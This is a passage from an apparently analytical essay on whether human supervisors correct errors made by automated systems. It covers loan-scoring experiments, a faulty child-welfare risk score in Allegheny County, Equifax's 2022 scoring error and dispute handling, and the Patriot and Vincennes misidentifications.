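Seeing the model's prediction closed about two thirds of the gap between people's scores and the model's. But the scores all fall in a narrow range, because these facts are weak predictors of default. Under the same formula, answering 30% for every loan would have scored about 0.806, slightly higher than the people who saw the model's prediction.

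Learning the outcomes made participants' predictions worse. After learning the first outcome, they were 2.8 times as likely to estimate a default risk of 0%. Many had apparently started to treat the task as a yes-or-no guess, and this score heavily penalizes such guesses when they are wrong.

In four of the five groups that saw the model's predictions, Green and Chen found no evidence that people relied on it less for loans it got wrong, as they would if they could spot its errors. The fifth group, which was also shown the facts that had raised or lowered each prediction, did rely on it less for those loans. But in a parallel experiment about defendants awaiting trial, people given the same kind of explanation relied on the model less when its predictions were better.

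Participants also misjudged the model's overall accuracy. Each saw a different set of 40 loans, so the model was more accurate on some people's loans than on others'. People who had seen it do well did not rate it as more accurate in any of the five groups, and in two groups they rated it as less accurate.

Some bad predictions in this experiment may have been impossible to spot. If the model estimates a 10% risk of default and the borrower then loses a job and defaults, the prediction scores badly even though every fact in the file was right. Participants had no independent information with which to catch an error, and Lending Club had granted all of these loans, so there was no wrongful refusal to correct. The result is strong evidence that people cannot find a model's weak predictions by reviewing the same data the model used. It is much weaker evidence about an officer who has independent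 information, such as a passport.

### Staff who knew their customers

People have a better chance of correcting a model when they have information it lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later, which is a form of lending. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit.

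On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit, and asked them to use their expertise and private information. Many had some of both. A supplier may visit a customer's premises or hear about the customer's plans. In one recorded comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

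The gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent grew by 18% more for suppliers with the slider than for the other suppliers. Those with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total.

Over the next two months, defaults fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Any payment up to 30 days late counted as a default, so many of these customers may have paid soon afterwards. Suppliers with the slider also had fewer debts go to collection agencies, and their customers' average score from the credit bureau Experian rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

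The improvement came mainly from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies and for private ones with such accounts, the extra adjustments made no detectable difference. One would expect this pattern if the slider helped by adding independent information, since the model probably had the least information about private companies without accounts. The researchers did not register these subgroups in advance, but a separate machine-learning method for finding subgroups gave some protection against picking convenient ones.

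The slider made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Orders grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it, so suppliers may have accepted the risk of worse payment to win business. This remains a guess because the order data did not identify individual customers. If it is right, whether some of these overrides were mistakes depends on whether the supplier wanted to avoid bad debts or increase sales.

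A published comment on the experiment, *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model's recommendations, but had no slider to remind them. Across the sample, lending differed from the recommendation by an average of 62%. The experiment therefore shows that some extra discretion helped, but not that the suppliers did better than if they had followed every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues made that stricter comparison and found that their bankers did not do better.

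### Underwriters against a machine

Human discretion looks worse in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared algorithmic and human underwriting in a randomised experiment. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

People and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come from riskier or more complex ones. Banks that let software handle the easy applications and send the difficult ones to staff could therefore be asking people to decide the cases where they add least.

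However, the experiment compared the algorithm with human underwriting and did not test people correcting the algorithm. An underwriter who is generally worse at predicting default could still recognise that an applicant is not nine years old.

Underwriters can also introduce errors into the data. Slides on the same experiment, also titled *Rise of the Machines*, cite earlier research by Berg and colleagues, who found that loan officers have incentives to manipulate an applicant's recorded details to get a loan approved. An officer who does this creates an input error and is very unlikely to report it.

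### Overrides aimed at contradictions

In a field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) found that people and an algorithm made better loan decisions together than either did alone. They gave evaluators either limited or rich information about each application, and either showed or hid the algorithm's reasons.

In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from evaluators correcting its mistakes in a fairly small number of cases. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the inequality between errors fixed and errors created predicts for an accurate system.

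Evaluators often disagreed with the algorithm only because they weighed the facts differently, and Wang and colleagues found that those differences did not improve the combined decisions. Disagreement was more useful when the algorithm's output seemed contradictory. In a hypothetical case, an algorithm might list an applicant's steady income as a strength and then refuse the loan for inability to pay. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons did not override it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so.

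According to ASU News, the evaluators' corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing loans to people who later defaulted. Lu does not give the size of these effects in the interview, so it is hard to say how much a bank would gain.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, and the combination also reduced gender bias. The two papers share two authors and vary the same two things, so their results may be less independent than those of two separate teams. Experiments outside lending offer more evidence on whether explanations help supervisors in general.

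### Why the results differ

Pay for accuracy does not explain the differences. The bankers in the trust game and the online workers who judged real loans both earned more for better decisions, and both did worse than the model alone.

Professional status doesn't explain them either, at least not in the expected direction. The bankers gained nothing from their models, while the online workers gained a good deal from theirs. The task may be the reason. Knowing about loans probably helps little in guessing how much a stranger will give back in a game, since no contract obliges them to return anything. The online workers could also move partway towards the model's estimate, whereas a banker had to choose one applicant or the other.

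The results are better explained by whether people had information that the model lacked. The bankers and the online workers had none, and they did worse than the model when they overrode or adjusted it. The suppliers often had some, and extra discretion helped them most with the customers about whom the least public information was available. This comparison between customers in one experiment is more convincing than any comparison between experiments, because the same suppliers used the same slider throughout.

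Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found similar evidence in ordinary lending to small businesses, where loan officers decided after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, meaning things they had learned that are hard to record in a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The study was not randomised, so the officers who gathered more information may have been better in other ways too.

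Extra information is not always enough, though. Contested customers still paid worse despite the supplier's knowledge, and evaluators in Wang and colleagues' field experiment did better when they could also see why the algorithm decided as it did. An officer who sees only a refusal has no particular reason to mention the applicant's age, even if they know it.

### The wrong age remains untested

Gaudeul and colleagues, Green and Chen, and Costello and colleagues all used real records and did not add errors to the inputs, so these three experiments did not test Rahwan's credit example.

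Two of the experiments could hardly have tested this, because the Lending Club data did not include borrowers' ages and Credit2B's customers were companies. The trust game could have, because both models used age and the bankers saw each applicant's age band. If the researchers had entered a 39-year-old as 29, the applicant would have moved from the 35–54 band to the 18–34 band. But the bankers had no photograph or passport that could have revealed the change, and no band included an age of nine.

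The closest result comes from Wang and colleagues, whose evaluators were best at correcting the algorithm when something was inconsistent. An application from a nine-year-old with 15 years of employment is inconsistent too. The evaluators noticed inconsistencies more easily when the screen showed the algorithm's reasons, and "applicant under 18" would be a very helpful reason. The comparison is still loose, because the contradictions in the experiment were in the algorithm's reasoning about an applicant, not in a mistyped fact.

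The experiment by Costello and colleagues resembles the other half of the example, in which the supervisor has information that the system lacks. But a supplier's impression of a customer is a matter of judgement, unlike a date of birth in a passport.

A direct test would be fairly simple. A bank could take old applications, change the birth year in some of them, and give only half of its officers the applicants' identity documents. Each group would need around 100 altered files, mixed in with many more correct ones so that the officers did not come to expect errors. Half of the altered ages should be absurd and the other half plausible but wrong. The correct files would show how often the officers overrode good decisions.

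The bank should also test the kind of system it plans to use. The models in the trust game, the Lending Club experiment and Credit2B turned facts into grades, percentages or credit limits. A language model might write a fluent argument for refusing the loan, which could make an officer less likely to check it. It might also write that the applicant is nine years old, which would make the error easy to spot.

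## Records of overrides in lending and child welfare

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created something close to that test, though with families rather than loan applicants. The county's child welfare hotline takes reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county began showing workers a computed risk score for most calls, but the fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares what workers did when the score was right with what they did when it was wrong.

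### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

For each child involved in a call, the tool estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home and the chance that someone will call about the child again. It turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but needs a manager's approval.

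Live queries of the county's database incorrectly returned zeros for some facts, so the model's calculation could omit part of a family's history that was still in the records. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to workers. Some mismatches arose only because the facts of a case changed later, for example when investigators identified a different perpetrator. The researchers excluded calls that the law required workers to send for investigation and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 cases.

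Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have treated calls with the same displayed score alike. The investigators' visits suggest that the workers chose well, since more than half of the investigated families with too low a score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band.

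These figures mean that roughly 30 of every 100 calls with too low a score led to services, compared with four or five of every 100 other calls. If the workers had investigated only 30% of the underscored calls and been no better at choosing which ones, they would have missed about half of the families in this group that received services.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label by declining to investigate 34% of all calls that had it and 43% of those that had it by mistake. Among calls with lower displayed scores, investigation rates did not differ as clearly between overestimated and correct scores.

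The 43% does not exactly measure the share of wrong labels that workers caught, because an investigation can be justified even when the label is wrong. Many of the mislabelled families probably had true scores just below 18, and workers would have investigated some of them anyway. Overriding a correct label was not always a mistake either. The county did not expect workers to follow the score every time, since a recent investigation or the details of the call could make another visit pointless.

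The difference may arise because an underscored family's records may show a series of earlier reports, which give a worker good reason to investigate, while an overscored family's records contain nothing so striking. The pattern is not universal, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

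The hotline workers had independent information from the call itself and from the family's records, which they could look up by a route the fault did not affect. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information was a key reason for the good results. They add that the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and that newer staff might not do as well.

The workers apparently never detected the fault. The tool displayed a number without the facts behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the problem if they had seen those facts. The workers might also have trusted the displayed facts and stopped opening the records. A worker who forms a separate view of a family can correct a wrong score without knowing that it is wrong, but the fault remains and can affect the next family. Someone had to compare the displayed scores with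 the records across many calls to find it. Gaube and colleagues recommend this kind of second layer of oversight.

Workers investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the wrong scores had no influence, which is hard to square with the rise in investigations of such calls from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards. If a badly wrong score simply left workers to their own judgement, one would expect the rate for those calls to fall back towards 58%. Perhaps the tool prompted workers to study the records more closely, or there were too few badly underscored calls to reveal a drop.

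The hotline study is the closest field evidence to Rahwan's example of the wrong age. The model processed a wrong fact as designed, the true fact was on file, and the person deciding could look it up. The hotline workers were also trained staff handling real cases, and no experimenter had led them to expect errors. However, an age of nine makes a loan applicant look riskier than they are, and the workers were worse at correcting overestimates of risk than underestimates. They had also heard a caller describe the family, whereas a loan officer may have little more than the form.

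### Overriding a credit score

Banks distinguish overrides by direction. A low-side override treats an applicant more favourably than the scoring system would, for example by lending to someone below the cut-off. A high-side override treats an applicant less favourably, according to *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, a guide from the compliance firm Asurity. If the software refused an applicant because of a mistyped age, lending to that applicant would be a low-side override.

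US bank regulators are wary of overrides in either direction. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found. The Federal Reserve's examination manual, as quoted by Asurity, treats few exceptions to policy as a sign of strong risk management. An adviser on BankersOnline, a trade site, reports "word on the street" that examiners look for discrimination if a lender overrides more than 10% of scores, but warns that this limit is not in the written procedures.

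Examiners have reason to worry about discrimination, because an officer who can make exceptions can favor people they like. But a limit on the number of overrides also discourages staff from correcting errors in a month when the bank's data is unusually bad. The other demand in the OCC bulletin, that banks review how overrides perform, is more useful. For a low-side override, this means checking whether the borrower repaid.

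A bank can judge its low-side overrides by comparing their default rate with the rate expected among all applicants just below the cut-off. Suppose that 10% of those applicants would default, compared with 8% of borrowers just above the cut-off (invented figures). If 8% of the low-side overrides default, the officers have chosen well from a weaker group. If 12% default, the bank would have done better to pick applicants from just below the cut-off at random. The bank can't check high-side overrides this way because the refused applicants never get a loan to repay.

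Banks rarely publish these reports, so outsiders know about default after an override mostly from banks that have given researchers access to their files. The results depend on why the officer overrode the score. In the small-business lending that Chen and colleagues studied, officers increased profits when they used soft information. At a large European bank that paid officers for the volume of their lending, the loans they got approved despite the score defaulted more often.

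### Officers who re-entered the data

That European bank did not let its loan officers override a refusal. It calculated a rating from facts such as income, expenses and debts, and rejected any application whose rating fell short of the cut-off. But the officers entered some of those facts themselves, and could change them and request a new rating. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 consumer loan applications from 2008 to 2010, for which officers requested 442,255 ratings.

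The bank's official systems kept only the last version of each application, but one risk management system, which most officers did not know about, kept every version. In one case from May 2009, a customer applied for a €4,000 loan. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the system rejected the application. The officer then raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. When the officer changed the debts to €19,000, the application failed again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

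Ratings ran from 1, the best, to 24. In January 2009, the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11, so applicants first rated 12, who had previously passed, now failed. Officers requested an average of 0.83 more ratings for these applicants after the change than before. This is much better evidence than a simple comparison of good and bad applicants, because officers treated applicants with the same rating differently once that rating meant refusal.

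Some of the new entries could have been honest corrections. Officers averaged nearly two ratings even for applications that just passed at the first attempt, so changing an entry was often routine. To separate correction from manipulation, Berg and colleagues looked at the share of borrowers who defaulted within a year:

| | One or two ratings | More than two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All loans, old cut-off | 2.2% | 3.3% |
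| All loans, new cut-off | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Loans that just passed the old cut-off | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Loans that just passed the new cut-off | 7.8% | 10.1% |

Across all loans, the gap was statistically significant under both cut-offs. Among loans with the same final rating, it was significant only for those that had just passed, where an officer had most to gain from a small change. Default was also more common when officers changed the entries quickly, and when they reduced an applicant's debts or expenses, which are easier to misstate than income. If the changes had been corrections, the new ratings should have predicted default better than the original ones, but the changes added nothing to the information in the original ratings.

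The officers earned a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor results manipulated more towards the end of the year. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes an experiment in which a company switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Lending rose by 31% and default rates by 28%.

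The supervisor who is supposed to catch input errors can therefore also create them. The bank had banned overrides of the score, but officers could still get the same result by changing the data they entered. An officer who found a mistyped age would have had to correct it the same way, by changing the entry and asking for a new rating. The bank's official records kept only the final version, so the honest correction and the invented €10,000 would have looked the same.

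A bank can tell them apart if it keeps every version and checks each change against a document. This bank required officers to file copies of the customer's identity card and a salary certificate, but later checked only a random sample of files. Age is therefore a relatively safe field, because a false age would not match the identity card. Debts owed to other lenders are harder to verify.

Staff entries can differ from what staff know even when no one is trying to win a bonus. Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared scores from a child welfare risk form with notes by the caseworkers who had used it. The scores often did not match the risk described in the notes. More than 30 US states had adopted the form, and developers have since used its data in more complex algorithms.

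### Three weeks of wrong scores from Equifax

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, collects people's borrowing records and sells reports and scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that calculates scores. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the server then used a fixed date instead of the current one to work out time-dependent facts, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) also lists the age of a person's oldest account and the number of credit inquiries in the past month.

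The credit reports stayed correct, but the scoring model received wrong values derived from them. The same kind of error occurred at the hotline.

Equifax told mortgage lenders that the error had affected about 12% of scores, most of them by ten points or less. The CFPB's order says that more than 600,000 people received scores at least ten points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. Equifax (2022) reported that just under 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more. Fox Business' *Equifax sent lenders inaccurate credit scores on millions of consumers* reports that scores were wrong in both directions, so this figure is compatible with the CFPB's 139,000. Lenders probably also made some loans based on scores that were too high, and those borrowers had no reason to complain.

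Far fewer people were refused a loan or charged more because of the error. Equifax said that only a small number may have received a different decision, while the CFPB wrote that thousands may have received worse terms. One woman alleged in a lawsuit that her score dropped by 130 points and that the monthly payment on her pre-approved car loan rose from $350 to $504, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against Equifax Over Glitch*. If so, the lender had a warning sign, since it had earlier offered her much better terms.

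Most lenders had no such warning, and a score of 690 looks as plausible as one of 705. An underwriter could have compared the applicant's oldest account in the credit report with the age that Equifax had calculated, but had little reason to recheck a bureau's arithmetic. Lenders missed the errors more from a lack of usable information than from automation bias, because even a careful officer would have seen nothing odd about most of the wrong scores.

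Equifax discovered the error in March and finished fixing it on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024). The first partial fix came on 6 April, at least six days after the discovery. The office does not say what alerted the company, so a lender's complaint may have played a part. Lenders did not hear about the problem until May.

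In *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, reminded them to have wrong credit data corrected and allowed them to set a wrong score aside and assess the application by hand if there was no time for a correction. But the notice is dated 1 June, nearly eight weeks after the fix, so for most affected applicants the lender could by then only revise a decision it had already made. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that lowered a customer's interest rate, and according to the Pennsylvania announcement, dozens of lenders and insurers did so.

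The CFPB found in its order that Equifax had put test code into a live scoring system and lacked reasonable procedures for updating it. Equifax agreed to the order in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action covering about 4 million people, while still denying that it broke the law. A judge has given preliminary approval, and the final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026).

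### When the applicant finds the error

People can check their credit reports and dispute an entry with the credit bureau, which must reinvestigate under US law. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB's order.

That figure can't be read as the number of errors, because some people dispute correct entries or dispute the same entry repeatedly, and others never look at their reports. The order gives figures for some definite errors. In March 2022, a second coding mistake at Equifax duplicated debts in collection that people had disputed, affecting 46,400 people's files. Equifax took until at least November to remove the duplicates, and found 10,000 more dating back to January 2020.

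The order also describes what happened to a typical dispute about a debt:

1. The consumer explained the problem and could attach documents. Online, the consumer had to choose from a short list of descriptions, which covered less than a quarter of the codes that Equifax used internally.
2. Equifax reduced the complaint to one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a short note, and sent it to the company that had supplied the disputed information.
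3. That company replied with a two-digit code meaning that the information was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it.
4. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax did what the reply said without any review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it.

If a lender recorded a payment correctly and Equifax garbled it, asking the lender will reveal the mistake. But if the lender wrongly recorded a missed payment, its reply will probably repeat the error. The consumer's bank statement could settle the matter independently, but according to the order, Equifax's staff did not look at most of the documents that people sent in online. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, the consumer had epistemic access but no causal power.

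Disputing an item repeatedly did not necessarily help, because Equifax presumed that a third dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information. Entries that Equifax had deleted could also return, for example when a lender sold the debt to another collector, who reported it again. In some letters, Equifax told consumers both that it had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item.

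The order forbids Equifax to accept a supplier's reply without checking whether it is illogical or conflicts with other information in Equifax's systems. Equifax must also review earlier disputes about the same item before it rejects a repeated one. Equifax's problems may not be unusual. The CFPB sued Experian, another of the three big bureaus, in January 2025, accusing it of conducting "sham investigations", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Paying $15 Million For Consumer Dispute Failures*.

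A mistyped age is easier to correct if the error is on the lender's own form, because one call to the lender may be enough. If the error came from a credit bureau, a sympathetic loan officer can override the refusal, but the next lender will receive the same wrong information.

### Refused loans and closed calls

Records of overrides are hard to interpret because people choose which cases to override. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 refusals and approves 100 of them, and 92 of those borrowers repay. The bank can't tell whether the officer is good at spotting wrongful refusals, because it never lent to the other 900. If 92% of them would also have repaid, the officer chose no better than chance, and the bank's problem is a cut-off that is much too strict. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accepting some extra defaults.

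The hotline data have the same gap. Investigators visit only the families that call workers select, so the figures on services provide no direct evidence about the families whose calls the workers closed. Whether a family receives services also depends on an investigator's judgement, which may draw on the same records the call worker relied on.

Calls were not randomly assigned to workers. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the types of calls vary by day and time, so workers on different shifts see different cases. A worker who often overrides the score may just be on duty when the score is least useful. The fault was not random either, since a query that wrongly returns zero can only erase history from a family that has some. The underscored families may therefore have been unusually easy to recognise from their records. If so, workers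 would do worse with errors that are less visible in the records.

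## Misidentifications in air defence and drone strikes

The public learns about military targeting mostly from inquiries into attacks that hit the wrong people, whereas lenders and child welfare agencies keep files on ordinary decisions as well as disastrous ones. An inquiry can sometimes reconstruct a decision second by second, which few loan files allow. But because inquiries usually follow a death, they are a poor guide to how often supervisors catch errors.

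### Two allied aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches its own missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

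The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

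The battery crew had few other ways to check the aircraft's identity. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Allied aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them at the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

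The query was also a weak check, because Patriot's software already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. When the crew asked again and heard nothing, they learned little that the label did not already reflect. Data from another radar, or a call to someone who knew the Tornado's route, would have given them independent information.

After this loss, commanders wanted a person to check before each launch. By Hawley's account, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries, still in automatic mode, would then fire without a further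 order. A few seconds later, one of them fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning from Baghdad and killed its pilot.

Better information was available this time. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations for the US government, reports that an early warning aircraft had tracked the F/A-18 and reported it as friendly. Patriot also tracked it, but as unknown, and did not link the two tracks. The person who gave the order had not been monitoring the available information and did not examine the supposed missile's track before giving it.

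Accounts differ on what the system got wrong. CNA says Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley says radar interference created a false missile track, and Patriot's interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for a missile and found the aircraft. If Hawley is right, the crew may not have known they had fired at an aircraft, and no one could have caught the error by examining the F/A-18 more closely.

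### What the inquiries blamed

The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, but it criticised those rules and the classification criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the training, which taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

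The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about both shootdowns. It found that the friend-or-foe equipment performed very poorly, as in many earlier exercises, and that air defence systems did not share data well. Patriot's largely automatic routine suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

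Even a very accurate classifier is dangerous when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An operator told only that the system was right 99.99% of the time would not know this. Patriot actually shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but the US Army Research Laboratory calculated that the two shootdowns made up 18% of its engagements.

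Crews were also out of practice at the work that might have exposed the errors. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Hawley adds that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience levels after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

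An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Tornado case is only weak evidence of automation bias. The crew looked for contrary evidence, and the lack of radio links, codes and time explains much of the failure. Automation bias better explains the F/A-18 case, because a friendly identification was available and nobody used it. However, the confusion about modes would have been dangerous even with a sceptical officer.

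Trusting the system also had benefits. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, almost certainly stopped every one, and lost nobody to them. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, so the rule prevented further mistakes partly by keeping Patriot from doing its job. No more missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

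### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that the ship's Aegis combat system identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this, contrary to a common account that Aegis misidentified it.

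Neither version matches the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and left that to people. It did measure the airliner's position, speed and height and record its transponder code, and investigators who analysed the ship's tapes found these data accurate. The message that the ship sent after the attack was wrong on every point in this table:

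| | Ship's message | Aegis recording at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Military code used by Iranian F-14s, plus a second code, 6675 | Only the airliner's assigned code, 6760 |
| Height | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

The airliner's code did not prove that the plane was civilian, because military aircraft can transmit the same type of code. But the tapes do not show the F-14 code or a descent before the missiles hit.

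The F-14 code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification used a separate device that listened for replies from one area at a time. He selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared, but did not move the listening area as the airliner flew away. The equipment made this human error easy because the area did not follow the selected aircraft automatically. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship.

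The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the console of the sailor who made most of them should have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect. The investigators also considered the possibility that he had confused distance with altitude, since the distance was falling.

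Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives another explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the Navy jet instead of the airliner. The official investigation found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion over 4474. The investigation's timeline shows that about two minutes before the launch, a sailor briefly selected a track numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew attributed to the airliner. The theory is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the sensor data were still correct, and the renumbering helped to mislead the crew.

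Several people could have corrected the error. The console of the officer advising the captain on air threats showed the airliner climbing, but he did not check it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he was reacting to people he trusted. He relied on his colleagues much as people with weak automation bias rely on a machine.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the attack went ahead.

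About 18 miles away, the crew of the USS *Sides* saw the same aircraft climbing. Two of them thought it was an airliner, and their captain decided that it was not a threat to his ship. This suggests that people could interpret the data correctly, but the two crews' situations were too different for a fair comparison. The *Sides* was not in a gun battle, and the airliner was not flying straight at it. The *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian boats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had sent books and equipment sliding off desks. The captain of the *Vincennes* had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and the regional commander, General George Crist, believed the captain had less than a minute for the decision itself.

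Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the matter. In Crowe's view, the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label, because it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". A standing directive required ships to give that kind of label to every aircraft coming from Iran. The default was therefore to fire when time ran out, unless someone had proved that the airliner was harmless. Crist ordered a change to the directive.

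The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, but it is not clearly algorithm aversion, because the crew do not seem to have knowingly rejected the data. The case shows that a human who disagrees with a system has not necessarily noticed something the system missed.

### Misidentification without a classifier

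People also misidentify civilians when no software has labelled them. CNA found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In these cases, troops deliberately attacked people they mistook for fighters, rather than hitting bystanders near a real target.

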